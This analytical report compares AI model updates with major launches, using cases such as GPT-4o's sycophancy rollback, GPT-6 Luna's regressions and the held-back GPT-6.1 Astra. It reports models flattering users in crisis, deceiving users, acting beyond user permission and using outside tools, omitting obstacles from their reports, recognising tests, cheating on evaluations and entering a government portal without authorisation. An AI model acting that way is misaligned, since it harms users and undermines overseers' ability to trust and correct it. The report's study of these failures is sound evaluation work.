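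The next check was an A/B test with a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a version called HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But the model's sycophancy looked like an improvement because the A/B test and the new reward signal both depended on users' approval. A small trial may also miss harms that affect very few people.

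OpenAI had another reason to be wary of the return rate. Its researchers had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, in findings that appeared online in March 2025, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, but the result was still a reason to ask why users kept coming back to HH.

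Only the last check raised concerns. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried each new model by hand in what the company called a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH had felt off, with responses that went too far in prolonging the conversation and validating the user.

The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both could be true if the testers discussed the problem among themselves but did not name it in their formal findings. But if the employees remember correctly, OpenAI understated the warning when it wrote that the model had "felt" slightly off.

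OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable measurements and launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

### The version OpenAI restored

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the Times that OpenAI returned its users to GG, a version it had released in late March. This removed the worst version, but Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. They say the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

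There were signs of trouble in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. GG came out on 27 March, so some of these people had probably been talking to an earlier version. GG looked like a success by the usual measures. Willison noted at the time that it had just reached second place on Arena's public ranking, which is based on people's votes.

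It would help to know how sycophantic each version was, but no published study seems to have tested successive versions of GPT-4o side by side. The evidence about the restored version is thin:

- CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT after the rollback whether it thought a reporter was a god. It answered that there might be ways to explore the idea philosophically, but that no evidence supported it literally. That is a more sober answer than many from the previous weekend, but it is only one answer.
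- Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a collection of published test results, lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5, which replaced it in August 2025. It does not specify which GPT-4o.
- The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes a test on which GPT-5 came top, with 87 points. The test's creator called GPT-4o a "glazer", slang for a flatterer, although it was not the worst model he tested.

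These results suggest that GPT-4o stayed more sycophantic than the model that replaced it. They don't show how much better the March version was than the April one, and outside researchers would now struggle to find out. OpenAI had offered the March version to other developers as chatgpt-4o-latest, but its release notes list no such access to the April version. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

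If the March version was a milder form of the same fault, it may have done more harm in total. GPT-4o was the default for about four months between 27 March and the start of August, not counting the few days of the April version. If the harm per day over those four months was only a tenth of the April version's, the total would still be about three times as large as the April version's.

The Times investigation gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The article describes ChatGPT as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout the spring and summer, well after the April rollback. It does not estimate how many of these crises would have happened anyway, and ChatGPT had so many users that some would have been in crisis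 whatever it told them.

### What OpenAI promised to change

On 2 May OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would block launches based on testers' judgement even when A/B results looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its other tests, and check models more thoroughly against the Model Spec. Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In an earlier account, it had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between several default personalities.

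Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's promises. By November 2025, users could choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". OpenAI also announced its May 2025 change to the image generator, which fits its promise to announce small changes. The promise to block a launch even when the measurements are good is harder to check, because companies rarely announce updates they have decided not to release.

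Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's candour but thought its reforms were too narrow. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he argues that a new test for sycophancy won't catch the next fault that nobody has thought to test for. He wanted OpenAI to test everything in the Model Spec and give its hands-on testers a veto over launches. He complained that the company had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. He quotes the technology executive Emmett Shear, who predicted that training on users' reactions would inevitably cause more problems of this kind.

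OpenAI's commercial incentives did not change either. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and experts cited by the Times said it was safer, but many users disliked it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes users' complaints that GPT-5 had forgotten their previous rapport. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

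### A fault caught quickly, or a warning ignored?

Defenders of frequent updates can point out that four kinds of checks failed to stop the April version, and that ordinary users exposed its fault in a weekend. OpenAI reduced the problem within three days of completing the rollout and reversed the update within about four. The old model was still available, and the company knew which update to suspect. OpenAI then published enough detail for other developers to learn from the mistake. Willison had called its first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

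Lambert is sympathetic to the people who made the decision. He estimates that a model like this has to pass hundreds of checks, and says that nearly all of them looked good and that models often feel slightly odd. He rejects the theory, popular among some of his colleagues, that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. People who train models' behaviour at the leading companies had told him that keeping users coming back was far from their main concern. That may be true of the people he spoke to, but employees told the Times that return rates helped HH stand out, and Turley confirmed that OpenAI tracks how often people use ChatGPT. A company can choose a flattering model because its numbers are good, even if nobody set out to build one.

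Critics reply that the public did not need to find this fault, because OpenAI's testers had already noticed it. Sycophancy was foreseeable, whereas real use is supposed to expose problems that nobody could have foreseen. OpenAI had warned against it in its Model Spec, a competitor had a test for it, and the team responsible for the model's tone had doubts about this version. They argue that OpenAI ran an experiment on hundreds of millions of people that it could have run on a few hundred, and judged the result by popularity.

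The critics are right about the launch. The episode is poor evidence that developers have to release updates to the public to discover faults like this one. It is much better evidence that developers should be able to reverse an update quickly, because the failure would have lasted far longer without a rollback.

Whether the testers should have had a veto depends on how often they object to models that turn out to be fine, which OpenAI doesn't mention in either of its accounts. A veto would do little harm if they distrust one update in twenty and are usually right, but it would delay many useful changes, including safety fixes, if they distrust half of them and are usually wrong. Mowshowitz's proposal partly allows for this, since the company could still launch the model once it had persuaded the testers.

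OpenAI also reversed the update quickly partly because of luck. People noticed the April version because its praise was ridiculous. The March version, whose faults were less obvious, stayed in use for months. Users may not notice subtler faults as quickly, and these may do more harm because people take the flawed responses seriously.

### Was it a small update?

For the April update, OpenAI retrained the model and combined at least three deliberate changes, one of which altered what the model was rewarded for. Lambert calls it a new set of model weights (the values of the model's parameters). The update was not a small change, although it was labelled as one and OpenAI expected its effect to be small.

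A defender of small updates could therefore say that OpenAI's update was not a small one. If OpenAI had released the feedback, memory and data changes separately, each would have been easier to judge and to reverse. In the example with three changes, the flattering answer would have won only after the third release, and the developer could have restored the honest answer's lead by withdrawing that release alone. But the first two releases would already have cut that lead from 0.30 to 0.06, and tests that recorded only which answer won would not have detected this gradual move towards flattery.

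The March update, which OpenAI restored, had also combined a change in personality with better mathematics and coding. OpenAI kept the sycophancy partly to keep those improvements. With separate updates, it could have kept the improvements without the sycophancy, provided that engineers could separate the two effects in training.

A slower schedule would not by itself have added the missing test. If OpenAI had saved the same changes for a major release six months later, the A/B test would still have favoured the more flattering model, and the release would probably have included more changes that could interact. Sycophancy can also rise between major versions. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score for Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, a statistically clear but small increase, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0.

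By late April, OpenAI already had the MIT findings, the emails from users and its testers' doubts, and a longer interval might also have given someone a chance to connect them. A major launch would have been more likely to involve red teaming. But these benefits depend on how the company uses the time. The researchers on the MIT study had suggested that ChatGPT encourage people to take breaks during very long sessions, but some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed, and the idea made no progress for months.

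A longer staged rollout would have limited the damage on either schedule. OpenAI went from its first users to all of them in about a day. Limiting the update to 1% of weekly users would have exposed 5 million people. Complaints began almost immediately in April, so a group that large would probably have produced some within a few days. At the rates assumed earlier, exposure over three and a half days would have been about 7 million user-days instead of 700 million. OpenAI would still have had to read what those users were writing, because their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably have supported a full release.

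## How do other updates and major releases compare?

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o was one failure by one developer, so it cannot show whether updates do more harm than launches. Answering that requires comparing other updates and launches on the same points. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's own tests found that two new versions had become worse in important ways. The company released one anyway and held the other back.

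### The GPT-6 Luna update

In October 2026 OpenAI brought GPT-6 to everyday chat, with GPT-6 Sol for paying customers and GPT-6 Luna for users of the free and cheaper Go plans. On 29 October, three weeks after releasing Luna, OpenAI updated it under the same name to give shorter and less flattering answers. The update also reached people who use ChatGPT without signing in, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* Plus and Pro customers get the updated Luna only when they have used up their GPT-6 allowance. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users by then, according to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, and most of them probably don't pay.

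OpenAI had good reasons to want this change. Tom's Guide describes a study in Science in which eleven AI models sided with users in personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. On 14 October Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it concealed features that made ChatGPT flatter people to keep them on the platform. Luna had also become long-winded. Its average answer on one of OpenAI's health tests grew from 2,920 characters in the August model to 5,289 in the October one, according to Wallstreetcn's *GPT-6今起免费用* (2026). The update therefore partly corrected a problem OpenAI had introduced three weeks earlier.

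The correction made Luna worse in other ways, which OpenAI disclosed the same day in an addendum to the model's system card. Infobae (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures. OpenAI showed those error rates only in a chart, but it gave figures for health. On HealthBench, its main set of health questions, answers became 12% shorter and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The score also fell from 27.2 to 22.8 on a harder set, and from 51.73 to 48.68 on MentalHealthBench, which covers conversations about mental health.

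These falls are modest but probably not just noise. The standard error of the new MentalHealthBench score, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 0.97 points. If the old score was equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, and the score fell by more than twice that. The HealthBench scores are adjusted for length, so shorter answers should not have lost marks for their length alone.

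Whether free users were worse off depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. In OpenAI's test of financial, medical and legal questions, answers with a factual error became about 62% less common when an earlier Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). The version of 29 October still made fewer factual errors than that August model.

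Suppose GPT-5.5 Instant gave 100 faulty answers to a set of questions. The August model would give 38. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the 7 October version gave 25 and the 29 October version gave 30. After the 29 October update, a user would see 70% fewer errors than in July but 20% more than the week before. A defender of frequent updates would point to the comparison with July, but the comparison with the week before is the right one for judging the update itself, because OpenAI could have kept the previous version.

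The benefit is harder to judge than the drawbacks. According to Infobae, Mixed, a website about AI, complained that OpenAI's announcement had no sample conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery. A large reduction might well be worth a few more mistakes about dates and prices. But the lower score on MentalHealthBench is a bad sign, since *FIGS* found that instructing models to flatter less also made them worse at supporting people who deserved support.

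The 7 October launch had its own regressions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the launch's safety report, includes tests of how the models treat users under 18. In the test of whether a model encourages teenagers to depend on it emotionally, Luna's score fell from 0.927 to 0.734, Wallstreetcn reports. If the score is the share of acceptable answers, failures rose from about 7 to 27 in 100. Results also got worse in tests involving self-harm, gore and sexual content. But factual accuracy improved on almost every measure, and Luna became better at resisting users who try to talk it out of its rules over several messages.

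Few other comparisons between a launch and an update are this closely matched, because the two releases came from the same developer, three weeks apart, and had mostly the same users. The launch seems to have brought larger gains and larger losses, as defenders of small updates would predict. But the scores come from different tests, so a fall of 19 points on one may matter less than a fall of two on another.

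On 23 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 for paying customers. Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2* reports that compliance with the rules for under-18s in difficult conversations about emotional dependence rose from 77.1% with GPT-6 to 94.3%. The new version also departed less often from OpenAI's default rules when users had a legitimate reason to ask, in 48.6% of tests instead of 60.6%. Someone who wanted a one-sided speech for a debate, for example, was more likely to get the other side's arguments too. GeekWeek reports that OpenAI gave no date for bringing GPT-6.2 to the free and Go plans, whose users had received both of October's versions of Luna.

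### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a revision of its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, which it had planned to release within days or weeks, according to a Wall Street Journal report that am730's *新一代AI模型「欺騙」傾向過高 OpenAI煞停發布* summarises. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had got worse in two ways. In alignment tests, which check whether a model follows human intentions and values, it was more deceptive and did not always report truthfully to users. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls *scope authorisation*, meaning that it carried out tasks without the user's permission and even used outside tools and services. For example, such a model might change a flight when the user had only asked whether it could be changed.

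The second fault could be serious, as a recent incident at OpenAI showed. In the same week, am730 reports, OpenAI apologised because its agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) had entered a data portal of Australia's public health insurance system without authorisation. The incident involved four Australian government websites in all.

OpenAI released the rest of the series despite the hold. On 29 September it began releasing GPT-6.1 Sol in the parts of ChatGPT meant for work and coding, and it added GPT-6.1 Terra there on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, about seven weeks after the Journal's report, with a system card dated the 17th.

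The new model may still have some of the old one's faults. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card as saying that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That resembles a mild form of the dishonesty that was part of the reason GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped. OpenAI also found that both models were less resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's rules), and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground.

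Even so, the hold supports the case for frequent releases. OpenAI could compare the candidate with a version already in use, and skipping one release did it little harm because another was weeks away. A company that launched one model a year would have had more to lose by waiting. But one cancelled release shows only that a developer can stop a bad update, not how often developers do so, and the Journal described such delays as rare.

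### Earlier failures, and an update that helped

New instructions twice caused Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to fail badly in 2025. In May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, after what xAI called an unauthorised change to its system prompt, and in July it praised Hitler. The faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 were less obvious, and Anthropic took about a month to fix the first of them.

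Major releases have gone wrong too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the component that chose between models failed for part of a day, and many users disliked the new model's colder tone. Sam Altman admitted the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout", according to Futurism. In February 2023, Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, built on an early version of GPT-4, to invited users. In long conversations, it threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five exchanges.

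At least one update brought a large measured improvement. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to better recognise distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The company says that responses falling short of its standards became 65–80% less common. The next numbered version, GPT-5.1 Instant, came out 40 days later. If OpenAI had saved the improvement for that release, people in distress would have had the worse model for those 40 days.

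| Case | Size of change | Testing before release | People reached | Time to notice | Time to undo | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, Feb 2023 | Major release | Limited trials | Invited users | About a week | Limits on conversations after 10 days | Threats and emotional manipulation |
| GPT-4o, Apr 2025 | Update: retraining with several changes | Fixed tests, A/B test, hands-on check | Up to 500 million a week | About 3 days | About 5 days | Flattery, including support for dangerous choices |
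| Grok, May and Jul 2025 | Updates: new instructions | First change bypassed review | Users of the social network X | Hours | About a day or less | Conspiracy claims, antisemitic posts |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | Major release | Extensive, with red teaming | About 700 million a week | About a day | Days, and only in part | Worse answers, distress at losing GPT-4o |
| Claude, Aug–Sep 2025 | Faults in the systems running the model | Missed by usual tests | 0.8% of one model's requests, later up to 16% | Weeks | About a month for the first fault | Worse answers |
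| GPT-5, 3 Oct 2025 | Update to the default model | Mental health experts consulted | Users of the default model | – | – | None known; better answers to people in distress |
| Claude Code, Mar–Apr 2026 | Updates: a setting, a bug and an instruction | Missed by usual tests | Different groups of users | Days to weeks | 4 to 34 days | Worse programming help |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, Sep 2026 | Point release | Alignment tests | No public release | Before release | – | None to the public |
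| GPT-6 Luna, 7 Oct 2026 | Major release | Published safety report | Free and Go users | Before release | No date for GPT-6.2 on these plans | Weaker test results on protecting under-18s |
| GPT-6 Luna, 29 Oct 2026 | Update | Published addendum | Free, Go and signed-out users | Before release | No date for GPT-6.2 on these plans | More factual errors, lower health scores |

The Grok cases show that a small edit can do serious harm, but also that a developer can withdraw one quickly. xAI said the July instructions were active for 16 hours, while OpenAI needed about a day just to carry out the rollback of GPT-4o.

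How quickly people notice a fault seems to depend more on how obvious it is than on how large the change was. Anyone reading X could see Grok's antisemitic posts. The first Claude fault was also small, but a user who received one poor answer in a hundred would have had little reason to suspect one.

Developers also undid the failed updates more completely than the failed launches. xAI removed the instructions it had added, OpenAI withdrew the April version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic reversed all three of its changes to Claude Code. Microsoft kept the Bing chatbot but restricted it, and OpenAI kept GPT-5 but restored GPT-4o alongside it for paying customers. This gives some support to the claim that small updates are easier to reverse, but the comparison includes only two launches, and the companies may not have wanted to withdraw those products.

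For OpenAI's releases in September and October 2026, how bad a result had to be to stop a release mattered more than the time to notice problems, because the company had the bad results before it released anything. It stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of increased deception and unauthorised action, but released both versions of Luna despite more factual errors and a worse score on teenagers' emotional dependence. Changing how often a company releases models does not settle where that threshold should be.

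### The updates nobody counts

The table cannot show whether updates or major releases fail more often, because it consists mostly of cases that someone noticed and reported. Suppose developers make 200 updates, of which four fail visibly, and eight major releases, of which two fail visibly. A list of failures would contain twice as many updates as major releases, although a major release was more than twelve times as likely to fail. Calculating either failure rate would also require counting the 196 other updates and the six other major releases.

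Even the total number of updates is unknown, partly because changes to instructions and settings may never be made public. From 29 September to 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced at least six releases or changes involving ChatGPT's models, including a new voice model and a faster version of GPT-6 Pro. Only two, the release of GPT-6 and the Luna update, affected the default model for everyday questions. One name can also cover several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were in use at the same time in different parts of ChatGPT.

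An update with no known fault may also be harmful. Even if none of the twelve changes to ChatGPT's everyday model between November 2025 and October 2026 needed a rollback, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% per release, because a developer with that rate would get through twelve releases without a failure about 5% of the time. Some faults also remain hidden because users have no earlier version to compare with.

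The gaps probably distort the comparison in both directions. Journalists examine a major release within hours, so its faults are more likely to become public than those of an unannounced update. But some complaints about launches, such as those about GPT-5's tone, are partly about losing a familiar product, which not everyone would call harm. Anthropic appears twice in the table largely because it published detailed accounts of what went wrong, and a developer that published nothing might not appear at all.

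### What data would settle it

Ordinary software teams report rough change failure rates, but no AI developer publishes one for its models. A useful record would list every change put into live use, including edits to instructions and settings, with its date, the tests it went through and the number of people who had it each day. It would need a common scale for the severity of faults, and the times when the developer noticed and undid each one. It should also include candidates that the developer rejected, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which would otherwise be left out. The size of each change could be measured as the share of answers that differ between the old and new versions on a fixed set of questions.

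Counting failures would still take a long time. Researchers would need about 1,100 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 4% rate at the usual significance level. One developer making twelve updates a year would take 95 years to make that many. If the rates were 5% and 25%, about fifty releases of each kind would be enough, and several developers could supply those together.

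Test scores would give an answer sooner, because every release can be tested whether or not it fails. An outside organisation could run the same tests on every version and keep some questions secret so that developers could not train on them. The developers' own figures are less suitable because their methods change and sometimes contain mistakes. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. According to Wallstreetcn, OpenAI has also acknowledged that models increasingly recognise tests, which makes it uncertain how well some results reflect real behaviour.

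To isolate the effect of the schedule, a developer could randomly assign users to two groups, giving one group an update every month and the other all six updates together after six months. Both groups would end up with the same model, so a difference in harm along the way would come from the timing. The developer would have to exempt urgent safety fixes and pay to run two versions at once.

The result would also unfairly favour the slow group. By the time its members received the six updates, the monthly group would have exposed many of the faults and the developer would have fixed them.

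## Are frequent updates tested less?

In spring 2025, OpenAI ran fewer kinds of test on a routine ChatGPT update than on a major launch. According to OpenAI, every release candidate went through the same four kinds of check as the April GPT-4o update, but only bigger launches got red teaming and system cards. If the company thought a model might be at the frontier of AI ability, it also tested whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

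This difference is partly reasonable. An update that makes answers shorter is unlikely to teach a model virology, so repeating the virology tests would usually find nothing. But narrow training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, so a developer can't be sure which tests are safe to skip.

By August 2026 the gap had narrowed, at least for one large update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports tests of the adjusted GPT-5.6 Sol on prohibited content, teenage users, long conversations about mental health, jailbreaks, medical questions and factual errors. OpenAI also ran biology tests on the model. This much testing may not be typical of smaller updates, because the same release gave free users a new default model.

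GPT-6 Astra, a major release, still got more testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and access within the company was restricted at first. Gray Swan, a firm that makes tools for attacking AI systems, helped test its defences. OpenAI also ran the model on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks based on OpenAI staff's work, and it was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of this extra care was a response to Astra's hacking ability, so a less capable model might not have received it, even as a major release.

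Edits to instructions and settings may get the least testing. xAI's change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 bypassed review, and OpenAI took 25 days to correct its mistake with reasoning time in January 2026.

### How long outside evaluators get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had spent six months on GPT-4 and that one current tester called the new pace "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the affected model was o3, a reasoning model, and that sources blamed competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

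METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, made a similar complaint about o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had tried only simple set-ups and that more effort would probably have improved the model's performance. Evaluators who run out of time may therefore underestimate a model's capabilities, including dangerous ones.

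The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, came out the same month. It says that the company will release more often and that "more frequent deployments require scalable evaluations", meaning tests that can keep up with its releases.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists published figures on how much time outside evaluators were given to test models before release. An AI model did the research and miclchen checked some of it by hand, so entries may contain mistakes.

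| Model | Launch | Outside evaluator | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red teamers | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
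| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing time fell sharply after GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it has not declined steadily since. METR had more time to test GPT-5 than it had for o1-preview a year earlier. The last two Claude models in the table fit the critics' argument better. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, and the British institute's testing time fell from eight days to three working days. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Two launches are not enough to show that the faster schedule reduced testing.

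All the models in the table were new releases, not updates under an unchanged name. Outsiders would struggle to evaluate every such update. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. ChatGPT's everyday model changed twelve times in the year to October 2026, so spending 20 working days on each change would have taken one team 240 working days, almost a full working year.

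METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports, all on named models. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but lists no report on the different version released in ChatGPT in August. It also lists no report on GPT-6 Astra, so a major launch does not guarantee a report. METR has also begun to assess developers' risks over periods of a month or more. This approach may suit frequent releases better because it doesn't require a separate study of each release.

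More testing time would not solve every problem. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated so often, for instance by extracting hidden answers, that the estimate ranged from about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure to more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust, and judged the model's abilities partly from test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

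### Why a small trial misses rare harm

Small trials on users, such as A/B tests, are good at finding common faults and very poor at finding rare ones. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000. The chance that a trial of n people contains no case is

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/100,000)

If an update harms 1 in 100,000 users, the chance that a trial of 100,000 people includes no cases is e^(−1), or 37%. For a 95% chance of at least one case, the trial needs about 300,000 people. If the developer releases the update to 500 million users, it harms about 5,000 of them.

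Even when a trial contains a case, the developer may not recognise it, because some people will have a crisis whichever version they use. Suppose 20 users in 100,000 would have a crisis during the trial with either version, and the new version causes one more. Among 300,000 people, the developer should expect 60 crises with the old version and 63 with the new one, but chance alone often moves such a count by eight in either direction. A first stage of 5 million users would produce about 1,050 crises instead of 1,000, which could still be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the developer would need about 32 million people in each group, and the new version would harm about 320 of the people using it.

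Staff might notice the problem sooner by reading conversations. A single conversation in which the assistant told someone to stop taking vital medicine would justify an investigation. But somebody has to find it among millions, and the harm may only become clear weeks later.

Satisfaction scores can also make a harmful update look like an improvement. If the same update raises the share of satisfied users from 80% to 82%, then in a trial of 100,000 people it will satisfy about 2,000 more users and seriously harm one person on average. The rise in satisfaction is far too large to be due to chance, but a single case of harm would go unnoticed. OpenAI had a similar problem when its A/B test favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o.

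### Testing on past conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating how often a new model will misbehave. Researchers take a sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details and delete the old model's last answer. The new model then answers the same message, but its answer isn't shown to users.

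Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the company uses another model to check each new answer for twenty kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts, reinforcing delusions or encouraging emotional dependence. If 30 out of 200,000 answers encourage dependence, the forecast is 15 per 100,000. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations and compare the two rates.

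Models can often recognise conventional tests, but the method's simulated conversations seem harder to detect, which is an important advantage. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled nearly 100% of conventional ones correctly. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, so it apparently could not tell the two apart.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by at least that factor, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in seven.

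Some individual forecasts were much worse. The researchers expected GPT-5.4 to encourage emotional dependence in 10.6 of every 100,000 answers, slightly below the 12.6 they had measured for GPT-5.2. The real rate was 32.1, about three times the forecast. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as forecast.

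For GPT-5.4, the forecasts overall were also no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. They beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases where a behaviour's rate changed a lot, but in only 3 of 9 where it changed less. This matters for frequent updates because a simulation that can detect a big deterioration may miss a slight one.

Some of the forecasts came after release, despite the paper's title. OpenAI registered its first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the method after GPT-5.4 was in use and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The team had not yet seen the results used to check them, so the test was still fair, but the company could not have used the April forecasts to decide whether to launch. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to reduce.

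### Do cheap tests remove the trade-off?

Automated tests make it easier to release more often without testing each release less. Once OpenAI has built the simulation, it can test another candidate without writing new questions, mostly paying for computing time. A developer could afford to run the same large set of tests on each release, whether it makes twelve updates a year or two launches.

Small updates may even make simulation more reliable, because the method assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. That assumption is reasonable if the update only changes the model's tone, but not if it lets the model book flights or control a computer. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method works after so large a change in what the model can do.

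Outside groups could also run a version of the method on every update as soon as it came out, which would give rough but independent results. When OpenAI tried this version with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

However, somebody still has to interpret the results. If a developer checks twenty behaviours on each release and investigates every difference large enough that chance alone would produce it only one time in twenty, it will get an average of one false alarm per release even when nothing has changed. That means two false alarms a year with two releases and twelve with monthly releases. If staff get used to dismissing false alarms, they may dismiss a real problem.

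OpenAI had to make such a judgement in August 2026. In simulated conversations with difficult users, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. An online trial showed no increase in bad answers, so OpenAI released the model and promised to keep investigating the discrepancy. The trial's result may be accurate, because the simulated conversations were deliberately extreme. But it is only reassuring if the trial was large enough to detect an increase in a rare behaviour, and the published account of the decision doesn't give the trial's size.

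Cheap tests also have blind spots that more frequent testing does not remove:

- **Very rare failures.** OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If one user in 100,000 receives one disastrous answer in a month, and people send an average of 200 messages each, the rate is one in 20 million. That is a hundred times too rare.
- **New kinds of failure.** Williams and colleagues assume that their search will reliably find an unfamiliar type of misalignment only if it appears at least ten times. With 700,000 conversations, that means a rate of roughly one in 35,000. The search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but this was the only new type in the study, and the researchers already knew about it.
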